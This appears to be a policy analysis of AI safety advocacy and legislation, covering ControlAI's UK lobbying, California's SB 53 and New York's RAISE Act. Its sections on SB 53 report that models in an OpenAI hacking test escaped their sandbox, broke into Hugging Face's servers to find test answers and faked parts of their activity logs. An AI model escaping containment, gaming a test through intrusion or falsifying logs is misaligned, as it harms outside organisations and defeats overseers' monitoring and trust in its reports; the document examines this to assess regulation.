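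By the following autumn, ministers sounded much more worried. In a written statement on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against AI systems escaping control, for instance by having organisations report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He promised to pass the cyber bill but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

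Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials also feared the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. The worry has some basis, since the institute currently tests models with the companies' cooperation. Narayan had told Parliament that ministers spent weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep that access. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

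On the five stages of a policy win, the results look like this:

| Result | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's promise of binding regulation | Before the campaign | Commitment, not kept by December 2026 |
| Lords debates | January 2026 | Before commitment |
| Emergency shutdown amendment | March 2026 | Proposed, apparently not adopted |
| 125 signatures | May 2026 | Before commitment |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | September 2026 | Proposed, without government support |
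| AI additions to the cyber bill | October 2026 | Under consideration |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Commitment to negotiate |

Nothing ControlAI asked for has been adopted, so there is nothing to enforce. The prime minister's plan is the closest it has come to a win, but ControlAI's contribution is hard to judge. Although ControlAI had briefed his office and given it a draft bill, Burnham attributed his alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He spoke soon after an attack on the benefits department that he suspected AI tools had made possible. García Martínez says visible harms and the speed of AI progress also helped interest lawmakers, so some of the debates might have taken place without her.

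### How much a signature is worth

García Martínez treats a public stance as proof that a lawmaker understands the issue and wants others to know it. It is better evidence than a friendly meeting, because she found parliamentarians too polite to tell her that she had wasted their time. She therefore judged briefings by what they did afterwards. The list also gave ControlAI people to approach when it needed a sponsor. Sobel and at least two of the MPs who co-sponsored his amendment had signed.

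Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, is a British precedent for turning lawmakers' signatures into legislation. Eventually, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion calling for a climate bill. The government announced one 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But 64% of MPs signed that motion, compared with about 7% for ControlAI's statement, and around 200,000 people had written to their representatives.

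Signing ControlAI's statement also commits lawmakers to little. Its opening reports what experts have said, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. Its last sentence asks the government to keep its own promise, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. The middle paragraph makes a bolder claim about superintelligence, but the statement doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI began pressing for one later, as its supporters learned more, so the 125 names can't be counted as support for Sobel's bill. Many signatories also joined without a briefing, so their names are weaker evidence that they understand the issue. A donor would learn more from how many signatories later asked a parliamentary question, spoke in a debate or sponsored an amendment.

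Most signatories also lack the power to decide policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI, which had concentrated on backbenchers. LEEP won its commitment in Malawi in less than three months because the officials it met had authority over the paint on sale and already had a standard to enforce. British backbenchers have no such authority over American AI companies, and Parliament has not yet written a comparable standard for AI.

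Reynolds was worried about how AI companies would react, so more MPs' signatures would not answer his objection either. ControlAI would need evidence that developers would keep selling to Britain under a binding rule. The cyber bill may offer an earlier opportunity. It was still before Parliament at the end of November, ministers were open to adding something on loss of control, and about 46 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the House of Lords, where they can propose the wording themselves.

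## Transparency laws for frontier AI in California and New York

Unlike Britain, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Legislators in both states first approved stricter versions, with mandatory audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. They dropped the audits and the ban to get laws that their governors would accept.

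### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity safeguards and ensure it could shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards.

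If a model killed people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. Even for the cheapest model the bill covered, a first penalty could have reached about $10 million.

OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a state law might be justified if it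 was based on evidence.

Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that employees who raise concerns have legal protection. It cited tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer, as a reason to make AI companies disclose their research on risks.

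### Building SB 53 on the governor's report

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the working group reported, he added disclosure rules based on its recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The state Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, before this change, so that vote doesn't show support for the disclosure rules.

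The Assembly committee approved a broader version 10–0. Wiener then narrowed it in early September to address opponents' concerns, and the committee's analysis lists what changed:

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The fullest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
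- The attorney general lost the power to update which companies the law covers. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Developers could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

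*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Even after the changes, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other trade associations opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

But Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53, writing that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Assembly passed it 45–7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and public safety.

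It is hard to tell which cuts were necessary. Dropping the release ban and the state board probably mattered most, because Newsom had vetoed a bill containing them. Dropping the audits is harder to justify, since Newsom's own experts had emphasised independent evaluation. Wiener may have given up more than he needed to, but he could have found out only by risking a second veto.

### The three sponsors

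In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps develop the bill and organise support. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. She was therefore a generalist, but by the time of SB 53 Encode employed lawyers who specialised in AI policy. The Secure AI Project's founders already knew the field. Nick Beckstead had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and Thomas Woodside had worked at the Center for AI Safety. Economic Security California Action belongs to a national network, co-founded by Chris Hughes of Facebook, that is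 best known for promoting guaranteed income.

The legislative record doesn't show how many people or how much money each sponsor devoted to the bill, so nobody can compare the campaign's cost with LEEP's. It does show how the Secure AI Project argued for the bill. In a letter with a coalition of other groups, the project matched each of four recommendations from the working group to a part of SB 53. Newsom had said he wanted a law based on evidence, and the letter let him sign one based on advice he had commissioned. The letter also described the requirements as minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

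The contributions of the other two are less clear from the record. Both brought experience from the SB 1047 campaign. Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic issues and may have helped broaden the coalition, which included labour unions, the University of California and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Encode has also defended the law since it passed, including through the Massachusetts petition against a federal ban on state AI laws.

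The sponsors share the credit with people who had much more power. Wiener wrote both bills and kept going after the veto. Newsom decided what to sign, and the working group gave the sponsors most of their arguments. Anthropic's support made it harder to claim that no frontier developer could accept the rules. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for the sponsors of SB 53. They might have brought a law forward by a year or two, or they might only have improved one that Wiener would have passed anyway.

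### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It calls them frontier developers, and it calls those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year large frontier developers.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

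The company has to explain in the framework how it decides whether a model is capable of such things and what it does if so. It also has to explain how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

Large developers must publish a transparency report, including a summary of their risk assessments, by the time they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

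California requires companies to keep the promises they write in their own safety frameworks, but it does not say how safe a model must be. A large developer that breaks its framework can owe up to $1 million. Precise promises are therefore riskier for a company than vague ones, which may encourage vagueness. New York has tried to limit this by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase California's law does not use.

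Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The whistleblower section protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

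Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises how few people the law protects. The criticism is fair for contractors, who include some of the outside testers most likely to find a problem. Employees the AI law leaves out are better protected than Winshell suggests, because they keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of illegal conduct, which now includes a large developer breaking its published framework.

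Only the attorney general can seek the financial penalty, and only from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no such penalty if they don't. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)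 finds that the amended version takes much of its wording from California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models costing over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Developers spending over $100 million in total on computing power | Same as SB 53 |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes, every year | No |
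| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Special whistleblower section | Yes | Yes, for some employees | Yes, including contractors | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
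| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

New York's law is weaker than California's for whistleblowers, but it may prove stronger in other ways. Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay its costs. These developers must file a statement of who owns them before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements, whereas California's agencies would have to go back to the Legislature for those. New York officials could therefore restore some of what legislators gave up, although lobbyists could press them not to.

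Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes, and a more flexible reporting deadline because a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. The final law addresses some of these concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million, and the penalty has to reflect how serious the violation is. Developers can amend an incident report, but they get no grace period for correcting violations.

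Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, said that developers would have to plan for every conceivable misuse, including many unrealistic ones, and that some developers might leave California. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices, which is good evidence against this. The law also lets companies use the safety documents they already publish with new models as their transparency reports. But if the burden is this light, the law may not have changed the leading companies' behavior much. Anthropic argued that the law would matter more in the future, when competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

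The trade associations had a better argument about company size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. The governor's own working group had also warned against using a company's size to decide who is covered. The Legislature accepted that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and said it might then need to pass another law. Covering them now would have imposed paperwork, the industry's other complaint, on companies less able to afford it.

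For frontier AI, New York's amendments have largely resolved another objection to state regulation, that companies face different rules in each state. Cooley thinks companies can design one compliance programme for both states if they allow for a few differences. A developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by following New York's. Both states can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, and SB 53 stops Californian cities from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

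The complaint is more convincing for AI regulation as a whole. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills from the 2026 session that cover employers, advertisers, healthcare providers and chatbots, among others. One would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone, which no other state prohibits. A company that uses AI in many states may struggle to keep up with such rules, but very few companies train frontier models.

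### Election spending and federal pre-emption

The industry can also try to replace the legislators or persuade Congress to override their laws. The pro-industry political committee Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target after he entered a race for Congress. State legislators considering a similar bill would almost certainly see this as a warning.

The industry was divided, however. Wiener was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, and by September employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had provided hundreds of thousands of dollars in support, according to Mission Local. Anthropic had also broken with the trade associations over SB 53, much as British American Tobacco broke with its rivals over the Philippine tobacco tax.

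Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that takes precedence. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then tried to discourage the states with an executive order threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws.

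Congress had not done so by early December 2026, nor had it passed its own rules for frontier AI, such as the FRONTIER Act or the bipartisan House draft from June. The House draft uses the same revenue threshold as California but would add the independent audits that both states dropped. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, so a weak federal law could undo the sponsors' work, while a stronger one could achieve more than they did.

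### The first complaint under SB 53

Before SB 53 passed, California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcement and related tasks would cost about $2 million a year and require eight staff, and said it could not do them without extra money. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains how to file them confidentially.

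Outsiders have struggled to judge how well companies comply. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". No penalty under the law seems to have become public in its first eleven months.

The best-known complaint came from The Midas Project, a small watchdog that had supported the bill. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and its published framework calls for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

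According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, which roughly means it can work by itself on long tasks. The company said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report that came with the model.

The Midas Project could make its case without inside information because OpenAI had published both the promise and the safety report. Companies had published similar frameworks before SB 53, but breaking one had mainly risked bad publicity. Under the law, the attorney general could ask a court to impose a penalty.

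But the watchdog could not settle what the framework meant. A company that writes its own rules can write them unclearly and then interpret them in its own favour after a complaint. The law exempts public statements made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time, and OpenAI would presumably rely on that if accused of misleading the public. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide which reading of it was right. There is no public sign that the attorney general has asked a court to do so.

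### A hack that no one had to report

In July 2026 the law missed the kind of incident its supporters had worried about. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in the system that separated them from the internet and escaped. They guessed that the company Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its servers to look for them. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

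OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, but SB 53 did not require it to. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out this gap in July.

The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident. Three of them occur when someone steals or tampers with a model and people are hurt, when a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, and when a developer loses control of a model and people are hurt. LawAI concluded that none of these three applied, since they require an injury, deaths or enormous damage.

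The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. LawAI thought the hack might meet parts of this definition but was far from sure it met them all. Outside investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show that the faked logs made a catastrophe materially more likely.

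The gap came partly from the amendments of September 2025, which limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Within a year, this meant that California had no right to a report on one of the most alarming AI incidents yet made public, though the change must have seemed minor compared with the loss of audits. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

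Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to prevent such incidents. Both had worked for the bill, so they have an interest in this conclusion. An audit might have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers did not know about, but it might have found weak monitoring. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. An auditor with a legal right of access could also have asked questions that OpenAI ruled out. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with the company's permission, but they agreed to look only at 18 days and not to judge its safeguards.

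The attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also announced an investigation. So the most serious legal threat to OpenAI may come from general laws that weren't written for AI.

The hack also changed the politics. Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September Wiener, Bores and an Illinois legislator called on AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and by mid-September Newsom had signed new bills on chatbots and independent audits.

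But two months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better incident reporting and stronger outside evaluation among the things California needed. The paper is broadly favourable to SB 53 and calls it a critical first step, though one of its co-authors, Cuéllar, helped lead the working group behind the law.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check online whether a large developer has published a framework and whether a transparency report appeared by the day of a model's release. A watchdog that saves old copies can also see when a company changes its framework and whether it gives a reason within 30 days. These checks cost very little, and two people could do them for every company the law covers.

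A watchdog can't tell whether a company reports incidents on time, because the reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Summaries of risks from internal use are also confidential and exempt, although the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

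It is also not easy to measure whether the law has made a catastrophe less likely. LEEP could buy the same brands of paint again and test them for lead, but there is no similar test for a disaster that does not happen. Suppose the law halved the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 82% to 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way. Counting smaller incidents might help, but better reporting could raise the count even while the danger was falling.

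Companies sometimes show signs of taking their frameworks seriously. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. But OpenAI had such thresholds before SB 53 and had just suffered a very public failure, so the law may have had little to do with the pause.

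From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature each year on the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. New York's first report is due a year later. California's reports will combine and anonymise the information, so they may show how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported none.

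## Which lessons carry over to new AI governance nonprofits

LEEP had several advantages at once that most AI campaigns lack. The table compares it with the other campaigns. The last column gives the furthest stage each one reached, from commitment to final effect.

| Campaign | Team | Founders' expertise | Ask | Opposition | Existing model rule | Testing compliance | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
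| LEEP in Malawi | 2 at launch | Generalists | Enforce the ban on lead paint | Almost none | Yes | Easy | Partial compliance |
| Three tobacco tax charities | 1 or 2 founders each | Mostly generalists | Raise or collect tobacco taxes | Tobacco industry | Yes | Fairly easy | No confirmed win |
| Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) | 2 founders, later 3 employees | Generalists | Spend aid more cost-effectively | Other groups seeking aid money | No | Hard | Before commitment |
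| Center for AI Policy | 4 volunteers, later 10 staff | Generalists, then Washington insiders | License frontier AI | Opponents of regulation | No | Hard without audits | Before commitment |
| ControlAI in Britain | About 3 advisers | Policy consultancy, no contacts | Binding rules, later a ban on superintelligence | AI industry, reluctant ministers | No | Hard | Before commitment |
| Sponsors of SB 53 in California | 3 groups, staffing unknown | Mostly specialists | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Trade associations | In part | Easy for documents, hard for incidents | Adoption |

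The tobacco charities also had a rule to copy and a fairly easy way to check results, yet none is known to have won a new tax. That suggests opposition matters a great deal, although two of them closed too early to test the industry's strength. Because the table has six rows and seven columns, almost any explanation will fit it.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. Ambitious Impact counts about 50 organisations in its track record, and people study LEEP because it did well. The two closed groups named in the table, the Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) and the Center for AI Policy, left unusually frank accounts. Many others must have closed without one, and some of them may have had narrow requests and capable founders. Successes and failures can also both have several causes. In CEAP's post-mortem, Bonde quoted the investor Peter Thiel's warning that a business usually fails for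 several reasons at once, so its founders may learn little from the failure.

### When newcomers can win

James Snowden, the grantmaker who changed his mind about newcomers to policy, also explained why lead paint suited founders with little policy experience:

- The rule was technocratic, meaning that officials could settle it mainly on technical grounds.
- It had little opposition.
- The field was neglected, so newcomers could quickly get to know the people who mattered.
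- Model laws and international agreements already existed.

He added that LEEP's team was unusually capable, a condition founders can't choose. He contrasted LEEP's work with aid policy in countries such as the United States, a crowded field with competing priorities. He didn't want to dismiss newcomers there, but thought that "coming in cold does seem tough".

The next table applies his conditions to five things an AI governance group might ask for. The ratings are rough judgements based on the campaigns in California, New York, Washington and London.

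| Ask | Technical rule | Little opposition | Neglected | Model to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good standards for California's voluntary AI auditors | Yes | Probably | Probably | Only from other industries |
| Reporting of near misses | Mostly | More so since the July 2026 hack | No longer | Partly, in three state laws |
| Mandatory audits | Partly | No | No | Earlier drafts in two states |
| A licence to release frontier AI | No | No | Partly | No |
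| A ban on superintelligence | No | No | Partly | No |

No ask meets all four conditions, but the standards for auditors come closest. SB 813, one of the laws Newsom signed in September, lets the state accredit independent organisations to audit AI developers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers don't have to use these auditors. If a developer does and someone later sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The state must set the criteria for accrediting auditors by 1 May 2027. Another new law, AB 1405, starts a compulsory register of AI auditors in 2029.

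This resembles the situation LEEP's founders faced in Malawi, where a law already existed and an agency had to put it into practice. Weak criteria for auditors could let a developer pick a lenient one and then use the audit in court. A small team could study how other industries prevent this and propose specific wording to the state, without needing a new bill.

Few people seem to do such work. Moses repeats an estimate by Nikola Jurkovic that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. That is few for a state where many of the leading developers are based, though LEEP was often the only group working on lead paint in a country. A new nonprofit would first have to find out what the people already working on this legislation are doing.

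CEAP and ControlAI both got plenty of meetings without starting as insiders, but they often had no request that the person they were meeting could grant. Expertise may therefore help founders more in choosing what to ask for, and whom to ask, than in getting meetings.

A narrow request also reduces the number of things two people need to do well. One commenter on CEAP's closure thought the charity had needed to do several different things well, and that an average performance at any of them would have made it fail. If a team has an 80% chance of doing each task well enough, its chance of doing all of them well enough is about 33% with five tasks and 64% with two.

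This evidence doesn't show how often newcomers win, even when Snowden's conditions hold. LEEP, the tobacco charities and CEAP all came through the same incubator, and only LEEP has clearly changed what companies sell. If LEEP's success contributed to Snowden's change of mind, that change isn't separate evidence for the lesson.

### Narrow asks and the laws they might displace

SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed the much stronger SB 1047, so narrowing the request probably got California a law sooner. Some commentators think the narrow version is also better policy. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment and give lawmakers the facts they need to write better rules. Ziosi and her co-authors, who are more willing to regulate, make the related argument that acting too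 early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. A law that produces evidence lets governments act before they know which rules work.

Critics reply that a weak law can take the place of a strong one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Newsom, whom the group quotes, said the bill "does a little, not enough". Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Wiener now says the governor should have gone with the original draft.

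So far, SB 53 has not stopped California from going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced new recommendations less than 14 months after Newsom signed the law. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and make companies report more kinds of incident. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

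This is good evidence against the fear that politicians will always be satisfied with a narrow law. It is weaker evidence that narrow laws lead to stronger ones by producing information. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. The best known, the attack on Hugging Face, became public because OpenAI disclosed it, not because SB 53 required a report. The recommendations also aren't law. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide what happens to them.

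The danger of displacement is greater in Congress, because a federal law can override stricter state laws. Founders can estimate how much displacement they could accept. Suppose a narrow law is worth 5 units of benefit, and a stronger law worth a further 100 has a 10% chance of passing later. If the narrow law cuts that chance to 5%, the expected loss of 5 units cancels its benefit. If it cuts the chance only to 8%, the net gain is 3 units.

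Nobody knows these probabilities, but founders can influence them through how they word a bill. A federal bill can set a minimum and leave states free to add to it. A state bill can give an agency the power to extend the reporting rules, as New York's does but California's doesn't. Accepting a weaker duty in exchange for one of these clauses may be a good trade.

Industry support needs similar care. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and then, after the hack, asked California to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune that a stronger law might also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. That self-interest is a reason to check how each clause would affect smaller developers before endorsing the proposal. It doesn't make the proposal bad, since Malawi's paint makers also wanted a rule that bound their rivals.

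A request can also become so narrow that it barely serves the mission, as CEAP's request about aid to the poorest countries did. In AI governance, a rule requiring companies to publish more documents could be easy to win but only loosely connected to safety.

The evidence for narrow asks comes largely from asks that became law. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are also closer to one success than to three, because New York legislators copied much of the wording of California's SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues say it inspired the Illinois law.

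### What could do the job of a paint study

A paint study compares products on sale with a limit that officials already accept. AI governance has no close equivalent, and people still dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The closest equivalent may be a study of which incidents a law covers. A small team could list every incident of the past year in which an AI model got into a system without permission, then apply the law's definitions to each. If there were 40 incidents and only four were reportable, the team could tell officials that their law didn't cover nine in ten. People could accept that finding without agreeing about extinction risk. The Hugging Face hack had a similar effect by itself once a state official confirmed that it fell below the reporting threshold.

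Such a list would leave out incidents that companies never disclosed, just as an inspector who buys only white paint misses the products most likely to fail. The study would also measure how good the rule is, not whether companies obey it. California will start publishing totals in 2027, and outsiders can then roughly check compliance. If 12 reportable incidents have become public and the state counts only five, at least seven went unreported.

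AI models are harder to retest than paint. LEEP went back to Malawi after nearly three years and could still find most of the same brands and colours. AI developers can replace a model within months, so a second test may cover a different product. It makes more sense to track a developer's procedures from one release to the next, such as whether it published its risk report on time and applied the safeguards it had promised.

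The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed the limits of this, because The Midas Project and OpenAI read the same documents and disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. A watchdog could prevent some of these disputes by publicly asking a company, before its next release, what an unclear passage requires. If the company didn't answer, there would be a public record that it had been asked and hadn't replied.

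Courts may eventually provide firmer facts. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. If the case goes to trial, lawyers can demand internal records that no watchdog could get, though that may take years.

LEEP has another advantage that AI groups can't copy. By the end of 2025 it had started 42 paint programmes, so it can learn how often a study leads to a rule. Only a handful of governments have real power over frontier developers, and a founder may get one or two serious attempts in a decade. Those attempts will be weak evidence of whether the method works, however carefully the team measures the results.

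### Estimating the value of an incident-reporting law

Founders can apply the lead paint formula to an AI law. Suppose a hypothetical group spends $500,000 trying to get a state to require reports of near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. The yearly benefit is the number of incidents the state would not otherwise have heard about. The numbers below are invented, but the last column describes what real data exist.

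| Term | Central guess | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 20% | 5% | 40% | A few recent state bills |
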